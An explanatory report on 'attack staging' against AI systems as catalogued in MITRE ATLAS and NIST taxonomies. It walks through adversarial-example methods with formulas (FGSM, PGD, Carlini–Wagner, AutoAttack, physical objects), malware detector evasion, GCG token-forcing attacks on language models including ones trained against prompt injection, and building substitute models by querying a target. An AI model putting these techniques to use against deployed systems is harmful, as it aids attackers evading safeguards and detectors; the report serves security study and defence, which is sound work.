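# AI Attack Staging: Preparing Adversarial Inputs, Substitute Models, Poisoned Data and Prompt-Injection Payloads

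## What attack staging covers

Attack staging is the work an adversary does before attacking an AI system. It includes building a stand-in for the system to practise on, altering inputs until a model gets them wrong, tampering with training data or model files, and testing the result. The term comes from *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions.

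An ATLAS case study of a 2020 research exercise shows the steps of attack staging in order. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to make translation websites run by Google, Microsoft and Systran produce wrong translations. They could not look inside the systems, so they submitted text through the public interfaces and used the translations they got back to train their own model. This copy translated nearly as well as the commercial services. Because they could inspect the copy in full, they used it to work out inputs that produced the errors they wanted. They then entered those inputs on the real websites, where Google Translate and Systran mistranslated chosen words, produced vulgar output and dropped sentences.

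Everything before the last step was staging. The strike itself consisted of submitting text to a public web page, which any visitor can do.

### Six techniques under one heading

ATLAS has two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is an adversary's goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics. MITRE defines one of them, AI Attack Staging, as the "techniques adversaries use to prepare their attack on the target AI model", and lists six techniques under it.

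Create Proxy AI Model means obtaining a model to use in place of the target. The attacker can train one using data and designs from public sources, replicate the target by querying it (as the Berkeley group did), or use an existing model. Such a model is called a "proxy" in ATLAS and a "surrogate" in many papers. This report uses "substitute model" from here on.

Manipulate AI Model covers changes to a model's internal numbers, its structure, or the files distributed with it, which may hide ordinary malware. An altered model can behave normally until it receives a chosen signal, called a trigger. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added a variant in which the attacker leaves the model's numbers unchanged and edits the bundled templates that assemble a language model's input text.

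In Craft Adversarial Data, the attacker makes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. ATLAS lists five methods. The attacker can calculate the alteration from the target model's internals, find it by querying the target repeatedly, calculate it on a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the target, make it by hand, or insert the trigger for an existing backdoor. In Verify Attack, the attacker then tests the attack on the live system or a copy.

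The other two techniques, Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands, are different because they use AI as a tool to make the attacker's material. MITRE gives the example of LAMEHUG, malware from the hacking group APT28 that relied on a hosted language model to write its commands. Deepfakes can also target AI systems, such as those that check faces. But making fake media and attack commands is a separate subject, and the rest of this report does not cover either technique.

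### Where preparation is wider than the category

MITRE classifies some work that would ordinarily be called preparation under tactics other than AI Attack Staging, including writing a malicious prompt in advance and assembling a poisoned dataset. The table gives each tactic's position, as of July 2026, in the ATLAS matrix, a chart that shows the 16 tactics side by side.

| Work done beforehand | ATLAS technique | Tactic and position |
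|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a substitute model | Create Proxy AI Model | AI Attack Staging, 13 |
| Altering inputs | Craft Adversarial Data | AI Attack Staging, 13 |
| Testing the attack | Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging, 13 |
| Altering a model or its files | Manipulate AI Model | AI Attack Staging, 13, and Persistence, 6 |
| Altering training data | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence, 6 |
| Writing malicious prompts | LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development, 2 |
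| Writing documents for an AI system to retrieve | Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development, 2 |
| Publishing poisoned datasets, models or tools | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development, 2 |

Some of these boundaries are hard to justify on principle. In ATLAS, Craft Adversarial Data applies only to "predictive AI", meaning systems that classify or detect. Reworking an input until a language model misbehaves is the same activity, but ATLAS calls it LLM Prompt Crafting and puts it under Resource Development. The description of that technique even includes retrying the prompt until it works consistently, which is a form of verification. Most preparation for prompt injection, in which text or media makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or developer's, therefore falls outside the staging column. The edited templates mentioned above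 are an exception because they are inside a model file.

Poisoning is similarly split between two tactics. The definition of staging lists "poisoning the target model" as an example, and the technique for poisoning a model includes training it on poisoned data. But poisoning the data itself counts as Persistence, the tactic for keeping a foothold, presumably because the effect outlasts the attacker's presence. Replicating a model by querying it also falls under two tactics, even though the attacker does the same thing in both cases. It counts as staging when the copy is used to prepare an attack, and as Exfiltration when the copy is what the attacker wants to steal.

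Attackers also don't have to follow the order of the matrix. Staging is in position 13, after Initial Access, Discovery and Collection, which suits an intruder who breaks into a company, finds its model and then prepares an attack on it. But the Berkeley group never broke into anything, and an attacker who practises on a downloaded model can finish most of the work before any contact with the victim. A security team that reads only the staging column, or expects staging late in an intrusion, will miss much of what attackers prepare. The rest of this report therefore uses "attack staging" in its wider, everyday sense, except when referring explicitly to the ATLAS category.

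The category has also changed along with the rest of ATLAS, so any statement about where ATLAS places something needs a date. ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE published with Microsoft and other organisations. Its data file dates the staging tactic to 13 May 2021, along with a tactic called AI Model Access. These are the only two of the 16 tactics without a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the file dates the other 14 to January 2022 or later. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics and 66 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases by May 2026, after a project with industry that had helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts dates only from 31 July 2026.

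### Sorting by the attack instead of the attacker's progress

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, instead classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. An attack may happen while a model is learning or after it is deployed. The attacker may aim to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output (a breach of integrity) or expose private information, and may have full, partial or no knowledge of the model.

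Under the NIST taxonomy, the translation exercise was an integrity attack on deployed models by people who could not see their internals, and the copying that came before it was a separate attack. The taxonomy has no category for preparation itself. "Stage" in the NIST taxonomy refers to the model's life, whereas "staging" in ATLAS refers to the attacker's progress, so a step that is early in one can be late in the other. For example, someone who poisons a dataset acts at the earliest stage of the model's life, but has already finished designing the poison by then.

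The two schemes serve different needs but share some ancestry. NIST's first draft on the subject, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), had five authors, four of whom worked at MITRE. The newest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), is also a draft. It again sorts attacks by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, which act through software tools as well as answering questions, and is taking comments until 18 December 2026.

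The attacker's knowledge is the most useful part of the NIST scheme for studying preparation, because it determines which preparation methods the attacker can use.

### Models, gradients and levels of access

A model is a function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. If x is the input and θ (theta) stands for all the parameters, the output is f(x; θ).

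Training is the process that sets the parameters. The developer runs examples with known correct answers through the model, and a loss function L turns each output into a single number that is larger the more wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step the other way:

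new θ = θ − η × (gradient of L with respect to θ),

where η (eta) sets the size of the step. After a great many such steps the loss is low and the developer usually freezes the parameters. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference.

An attacker can use the same calculation but hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. The slopes then give the effect of each small change to the input. For example, a toy spam filter might score a message as 3a − 2b, where a is the number of links and b is the number of words familiar from the recipient's earlier mail, and block anything above zero. A message with two links and one familiar word scores 4, so the filter blocks it. The gradient of the score with respect to (a, b) is (3, −2), so each link removed lowers the score by 3 and each familiar word added lowers it by 2. Removing both links lowers the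 score to −2, and the message gets through. Real models have far more inputs and their slopes change from point to point, but the principle is the same.

Gradient-based methods that work on images need adapting for text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers set during training. Gradients can be computed for the embeddings, but an attacker can normally submit only tokens, and a small change to a token's embedding usually gives one that matches no token. Many systems that look up documents also use embeddings. They compute one for each passage and fetch the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's, so an attacker who wants a document to be retrieved has to write it with an embedding close to that of the expected question.

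How much of this an attacker can use depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. In the toy filter, that means knowing the 3 and the −2. With black-box access, the attacker cannot see these internals. If the filter at least returns its score, the attacker can recover both numbers with three messages: one to start from, the same one with an extra link, and the same one with an extra familiar word. If it returns only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker has to search for messages near the dividing line, which takes more attempts. An attacker who cannot query the filter at all has to rely on guesswork and substitute models. Gray-box access falls between white-box and black-box, with the attacker knowing only some details of the system. Kaspersky's researchers, for example, knew only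 which features of a file one of their company's malware detectors examined, and most of their modified files evaded it.

MITRE's AI Model Access tactic covers four techniques for reaching a model. The attacker may hold the full model, query it through an inference API (an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs), reach it indirectly through a product built on it, or influence the physical surroundings from which its sensors collect data. According to MITRE, adversarial examples work best when the attacker has full access and optimises them directly on the target, while black-box methods are generally less effective, need more queries, and may use an interface that the victim is monitoring.

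### Why offline work leaves nothing to observe

Staging differs from most of what a security team deals with because it can happen outside the systems that the defender or a supplier controls. Defenders find attackers through traces on those systems, such as logged queries, new accounts, odd network connections and altered files. An attacker who trains a substitute model and crafts inputs on a private machine leaves none of these traces. MITRE therefore describes techniques performed offline as "difficult to mitigate" in its definition of the tactic.

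In the translation exercise, the services could in principle have noticed the first step, collecting translations, although the requests were like those their customers send all day. They could not see the group train the copy or work out the inputs, so the next event visible to them was the attack. If the group had started from a ready-made translation model, it would not have needed to collect translations, leaving the services no such requests to notice. Even then, MITRE points out that a company hosting its own public models or datasets may learn who has downloaded them.

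Testing need not expose the attacker much more. An attacker can test on an offline copy of the model or with very few queries, and an attack that works in one test may work on many devices that run copies of the same model. Limits on how often users can query a service, a common defence, therefore do little against attacks that need few queries or none. Many applications rent the same underlying model from one provider, so an attacker can open an account with that provider, look for weaknesses there, and then attack an application that uses the model. This work happens online, where the provider can log it, but the application's owner can't see it.

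An attacker working offline tests inputs on a substitute model that only approximates the target, so an input that fools the substitute may fail on the target. The attacker can reduce this uncertainty by building a closer substitute or by testing on the target itself, but both require queries to the target, which the defender could record.

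## Crafting inputs with full access to the model

An attacker with white-box access can compute adversarial examples directly on the target model. Most of the theory starts from this case, and attackers run the same calculations on substitute models when they can't see the target's internals.

Let x be the original input, y its correct label and δ (delta) the change. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

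maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss from training and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Any wrong answer will do here. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, w, minimises L(f(x + δ; θ), w) within the same budget. In both cases x + δ must remain a valid input, which for an image means that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

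The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three common ways to measure it: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Most of the image results below use L∞, which lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε. A typical ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

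These measures roughly approximate what a person would notice. The budget is a research convention that makes results comparable. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can ignore the budget.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an input's 100 values by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the input scores +2. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.3. The attacker does the most damage by subtracting 0.3 wherever the weight is positive and adding 0.3 wherever it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and together they lower it by 3. The new score is −1, so the answer flips to "no".

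Random changes of the same size do much less. If each value goes up or down by 0.3 at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √100 = 0.3, so the score usually ends up between about 1.7 and 2.3. Reaching zero by chance would take a shift of more than six standard deviations.

The gap between the worst-case shift and the random shift grows with the number of inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the worst-case shift as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The random shift grows only with the square root of n. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, changing each input by 0.003 can move the score by 3, while random changes of that size typically move it by 0.03. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000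 inputs.

This is also why training with random noise is a poor defense. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two kinds of random noise when training a network on handwritten digits. Worst-case changes still caused errors on 86.2% of the test images with one kind and 90.4% with the other, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### One step along the gradient

A neural network is not linear, but its gradient describes the straight-line function that fits it best near a given input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, treats the network as if it were that function:

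x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x).

The attack needs only one gradient calculation. The attacker runs the model on x, computes the slope of the loss for each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction. The size of the slope doesn't matter because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so a smaller move would leave some of the allowed change unused.

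On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large change, but people can still read the digits. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this linearity assumption. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined at bends, so if the assumption held strictly, an input and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that there were more bends in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

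That rules out the strict version of the explanation, but not a looser one. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from ordinary images to adversarial ones and found that the network's raw score for the wrong answer changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. The score can bend many times along such a line and still follow a steady trend, which is enough for FGSM to work. When the bends do matter, a single large step can fail.

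### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

next x′ = Π( x′ + α × sign(gradient of L at x′) ).

Here α (alpha) is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region back to its edge. Under L∞ this is clipping. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.54, the projection resets it to 0.53. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the run from several others.

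Taking several small steps can succeed much more often than FGSM's single step. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images, while ten smaller steps starting from the original image succeeded on 99.6%. However, the ten-step images fooled most other models less often than the FGSM images did.

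An attacker who climbs the loss step by step may stop at a small local peak and miss a much higher one. To test how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart, but almost all had nearly the same height. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones. They could not rule out a few isolated high peaks, but their result suggested that an attacker needs few restarts, and PGD became the standard test of whether a model resists attack.

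### A better objective than the training loss

Carlini and Wagner had asked a slightly different question a year earlier. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the damage, they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer w:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × g(x + δ).

The first term keeps the change small, g measures how far the attack is from succeeding, and the constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image, and if c is too large, the search moves quickly to any image that succeeds, however much it differs from the original. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that produced a successful attack.

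Their main contribution was the choice of g. A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(i) for the logit of label i, they used

g = max( [largest z(i) among labels other than w] − z(w), −κ ).

The bracketed difference is how far w's score falls below the highest score among the other answers. It is zero when the two scores are equal. The attacker can use κ (kappa) to require that w's score exceed the others by a chosen amount, so that the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

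The attack uses logits because probabilities saturate. When a network gives the right answer a probability near 1, small changes to the image barely affect that probability, so its gradient is close to zero where the attacker has to start. For one objective based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both points.

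In their comparison on handwritten digits, which targeted the hardest wrong digit in each case, attacks using a margin computed from logits succeeded every time, while attacks using the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded 18% of the time. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a milder effect on two small networks, where switching the objective from logits to probabilities cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 88.62% on one and 93.41% on the other.

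Pixel values in a valid image have to stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker optimises an unrestricted variable v and sets each pixel to ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always stays in that range. Image files also store brightness in whole steps, and rounding to those steps can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time after rounding.

Defensive distillation retrains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, and had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded against it on 100% of images. The distilled networks still had adversarial examples, which the earlier attacks had failed to find.

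### Removing the attacker's tuning errors

Papers nevertheless kept reporting defences that withstood only badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these faulty evaluations to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its loss function. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model.

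Its version of PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. This lets the attack explore the permitted region widely before refining the result.

The new loss function deals with a subtler form of saturation. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, since the highest logit stays highest. But it pushes the leading probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner's margin avoids the rounding but still grows with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein divided the margin by another difference between logits:

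DLR loss = −( z(y) − largest other z ) / ( z₁ − z₃ ),

where z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For logits of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000 it is also −0.5, so rescaling no longer hides anything.

AutoAttack runs its improved PGD once with the usual loss and once with the new one. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

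Croce and Hein tested 49 defended models that give the same answer every time they see the same input. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. One model kept 89.48% accuracy when the improved PGD maximised the usual loss and 0% when the same attack maximised the new loss.

The next table shows successively better attacks on one network design. Mądry and colleagues trained the network on adversarial examples as a defence, using a budget of 8/255 and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Croce and Hein's copy scored 87.14% without an attack, slightly below the figure in the first row.

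| Attack | Accuracy that remains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
| FGSM | 56.1% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | Mądry and colleagues |
| Carlini–Wagner margin, 30 steps | 46.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |

A single step causes most of the fall, and 20 steps remove about ten points more. AutoAttack removes less than two further points on this network, unlike on the model that went from 89.48% to 0%. An attacker facing an undefended classifier has little reason to use AutoAttack, because ten plain steps succeed nearly every time. It is more useful for testing whether a defence works, since a weaker attack may fail even when the defence is poor.

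AutoAttack is still used, but some models require changes to it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) omits the DLR attack because its detectors have only two classes, real and fake, and the DLR formula needs a third logit.

### Objects that must work from every angle

All of these methods assume the model receives exactly the numbers the attacker computed. A printed pattern reaches the model through a camera, and variation in distance, angle, lighting or focus often stops a finely calculated change from working.

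Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, brought the variation into the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises an average:

maximise the average over T of [ log P(w | T(x′)) − λ × d(T(x′), T(x)) ].

T is a random transformation, such as a rotation or brightness change. P(w | T(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the chosen wrong answer after the transformation. The distance d compares the altered and original objects as the camera would see them, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily visible differences count. At every step the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, computes a gradient through each one and updates x′ using the average. For a solid object, T includes the calculation that turns a surface pattern into a picture from a given viewpoint.

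The attack succeeded less often as the conditions became harder to model. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.4% of the time on average for flat images under simulated changes, and 83.4% for simulated solid objects. Athalye and colleagues then made two objects on a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59%. It recognised the turtle in 2% and the baseball in 10%. Attackers also have to trade reliability against concealment, because covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change.

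The averaging also helps with purely digital images. Mamede and colleagues combined it with a Carlini–Wagner margin and, at each of 100 steps, averaged over ten small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and additions of noise.

A recent driving study adds protection against the worst conditions to protection against average ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, examined whether a car driving ahead with a screen on its back could lead a camera-guided car to a destination of the attacker's choosing. They prepared the screen images in advance, one for each of five steering directions. While one part of the calculation improved the image over many sampled road scenes, another searched for bounded changes to the background and to other sensor signals that would make it fail:

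minimise over the image [ maximise over the surroundings ( loss for the wanted steering ) ].

In simulation, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two research driving models. It succeeded less often on longer routes. With one junction, it succeeded on 12 of 13 routes against one model and all 13 against the other. With three junctions, it succeeded on 10 of 13 against each. On a single route tested under 14 combinations of weather and light, it failed to lead the car the full distance under three of them. Heavy rain blurred the image in two of these cases, and in the third a low sun reflected off the back of the leading car and shifted the colours.

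The physical evidence is much more limited. Sun and colleagues tested small model cars indoors, using a phone as the screen and instructing the following car to go straight. In one of their two settings, its steering averaged 1.4° to the right without an attack, 20.5° to the left with the "left" image and 13.1° to the right with the "right" image. This shows that such images can steer a real camera-guided vehicle on a short indoor track, but not that anyone could divert a full-sized car across a city. In the main tests, the attacker also had the driving model's parameters or a closely similar model.

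### Files that must still run

With images, the attacker can directly edit the numbers that the model takes as input. A malware detector's input is often a list of features that a program extracts from a file, such as which system functions the file calls. The attacker can use gradients to work out which features to raise or lower, but still needs a working file with those features, which might not exist.

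Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, where the model does its calculations, from the problem space of real objects. For software, feature extraction usually can't be reversed, so the attacker can't turn a list of features back into a file. Extraction is also usually not a smooth function, so gradients do not pass through it to the file. The attacker has to apply one of a set of permitted edits, extract the features again and check the result. An edit that adds a useful feature often adds unwanted ones too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

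They set out four constraints that any such attack has to meet:

- The attacker must have suitable edits available. It may be possible to add code but not to remove any.
- The object must keep its original function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the attacker runs tests.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive any cleaning before the model sees it. For example, one earlier attack declared permissions that an app never used, and a simple check for unused permissions would remove them.

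Meeting these constraints is hard but feasible. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of it. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce.

The second constraint also affects how to read success rates in this field. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) separates altered files that are formally valid but do not run, files that run but no longer do what they were written to do, and files that keep their full function. Only the last kind is useful to an attacker. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) defines the attack so that changes must come from a fixed set of discrete actions and leave the program's meaning unchanged. *Tarallo* (2025), which adapts FGSM to sequences of system calls, tests the altered sequence and the rebuilt program separately. A success rate measured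 only on the sequence may count sequences that cannot be turned into a program.

Gradients remain useful when a detector reads a file's raw bytes, since some of those bytes have no effect on how the program runs. *Phantomware* (2026), a study that generates altered malware to train better detectors, uses gradients to find which of these bytes affect the detection score most. A byte can take only 256 values, so the method replaces each selected byte with the valid value whose embedding is nearest to where the gradient points.

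### Text, where nothing can change slightly

Text poses the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the attacker can submit only whole tokens and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them or more.

The objective is easy to write down. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The attacker picks a wanted output, w₁ to wₙ, and looks for a short sequence of tokens s that makes this output likely when it appears in the input. The token-forcing loss is

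L(s) = − Σ log p( wᵢ | the input containing s, followed by w₁ … wᵢ₋₁ ).

The sum has one term for each wanted token, and the term is larger when the model gives that token a lower probability after the wanted tokens before it. If the wanted output has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99. If a change to s raises the second probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.61. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to produce the wanted output.

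Lowering this loss by trial and error would be slow. With 15 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 1.5 million ways to replace a single token, and testing them all would take 1.5 million runs of the model.

A single gradient calculation lets the attacker estimate the effect of each of the 1.5 million swaps. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token in use is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the model's table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. Because this is ordinary arithmetic, the attacker can compute the slope of the loss for every entry, including those for tokens not in use. If the slope is 0.4 for the current token and −1.1 for a candidate, the estimated change in loss from the swap is −1.1 − 0.4 = −1.5.

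The estimates are crude because they assume a small change, whereas a swap replaces the whole token. The attacker therefore uses them only to shortlist candidates, then runs the model on each one, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and repeats the process. This method, introduced in 2023, is called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). "Greedy" refers to taking the best available swap in each round, and "coordinate" to changing one position at a time, unlike FGSM, which changes every input value slightly.

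GCG is now the starting point for a large family of methods. *Claudini* (2026), a study of how well AI agents can improve such attacks, used 33 existing methods for comparison. Some swap tokens as GCG does, some optimise a continuous blend of tokens and convert it to real ones, and others search without gradients. The study excluded token sequences that change when converted to text and back. A model splits the text it receives into tokens afresh, so the result can differ from the sequence the attacker optimised.

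White-box attacks of this kind can work even on models trained to resist them. *Claudini* tested attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it against prompt injection. After automated tuning, the best existing method it tested forced the model to output a fixed word in 82% of cases, and the methods the agents designed themselves did better.

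## Building a substitute for the target model

Most attackers can't run these calculations on the target because its parameters are on someone else's servers, so they need a substitute. MITRE says a substitute is meant to simulate complete access to the target "in a fully offline manner".

### Gathering, querying or downloading

ATLAS lists three ways to obtain a substitute model: training one on gathered material, replicating the target by querying it, and using an existing model. They differ in cost, in what the attacker has to know, and in the traces they leave.

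Gathering works because companies often train a published architecture on private data. Papers and blog posts by a company's staff may reveal the architecture, and a public dataset for the same task may stand in for the private one. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) used this method against systems that classify network traffic as ordinary or hostile, including seven language models that read each traffic record as text. The attacker in this study never queries the target. Li trained a decision-tree model on public benchmark data and altered the records until that model misclassified them.

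Decision trees have no usable gradients, so one of Li's methods estimated the slopes by changing one feature slightly at a time and rerunning the model. On one dataset, this took 420 runs for each altered record. On a private substitute, those runs take only a little computing time. Li's substitute learned from the same benchmarks that supplied the test traffic, an advantage a real attacker may lack because a company's own traffic could look quite different.

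By querying the target, an attacker can build a substitute that imitates that particular model, including its errors, but this requires contact with the target. Using an off-the-shelf model takes the least effort, though the attacker has to guess what kind of model the target is.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Main cost | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on gathered material | Similar data and some idea of the design | Collecting data, training | Downloads or registrations, sometimes on the victim's own site |
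| Replicate by querying | A way to submit inputs and see answers | Query fees, training | Every query, in the provider's logs |
| Use an existing model | A guess at the target's type | Hardware to run it | At most a download from a public site |

MITRE also rates how far each technique has progressed outside the laboratory. The first two routes are rated "Demonstrated", meaning someone has shown them on a realistic system, and the third only "Feasible", meaning research supports it. The lower rating probably reflects the case studies MITRE has collected, since a download that leaves hardly any trace will seldom appear in one. It can't reflect difficulty, because downloading a model is easier than training one.

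### Learning from labels alone

The best-known method for replicating a target model comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). The paper assumes an attacker who has no large dataset, knows nothing about the target's design and sees only the label it gives each input, without probabilities.

Such an attacker can't simply label everything. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions. Random inputs don't help either: when Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise, their substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target normally handles. They needed a way to choose informative inputs, and they used the half-trained substitute to choose them:

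1. The attacker collects a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit from 0 to 9.
2. The attacker picks a design that suits the task. For images, this would usually be a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over the picture.
3. The attacker sends the images to the target and records the labels.
4. The attacker trains the substitute on these labelled images.
5. For every image in the set, the attacker makes a new one, adds it to the set and returns to step 3.

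The new image in step 5 comes from

new x = x + λ × sign( slope of the substitute's output for label y, with respect to x ),

where y is the label the target gave x and λ (lambda) is the step size, usually 0.1. The full table of slopes, for every output and every input, is called the Jacobian, so the method is known as Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. Suppose an input has two values, 0.4 and 0.6, and the slopes for its label are 0.8 and −0.2. The new point is then (0.5, 0.5). The formula resembles FGSM, but its purpose here is to find places where the substitute's output changes quickly and ask the target about them. Where the substitute has its boundaries wrong, the target's label corrects it in the next round of training.

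Each round doubles the set. Starting from 100 images, six rounds bring the total to 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries.

Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically from uploaded data. They had uploaded the training images themselves, but MetaMind's system chose the model's design and kept its parameters hidden. The attack started with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the substitute correctly classified only 67% of ordinary test digits, against about 95% for the target. They then used FGSM on the substitute to alter images, with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of them. A second substitute, which started from 150 standard test images, reached 81.20% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the images altered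 with it.

These rates include the roughly one digit in twenty that the classifier would have misread anyway, and a budget of 0.3 is large. Still, the results show that a substitute that reads digits poorly can produce effective attacks. Similarly, for traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced attacks at least as successful as those from two substitutes with about 71%.

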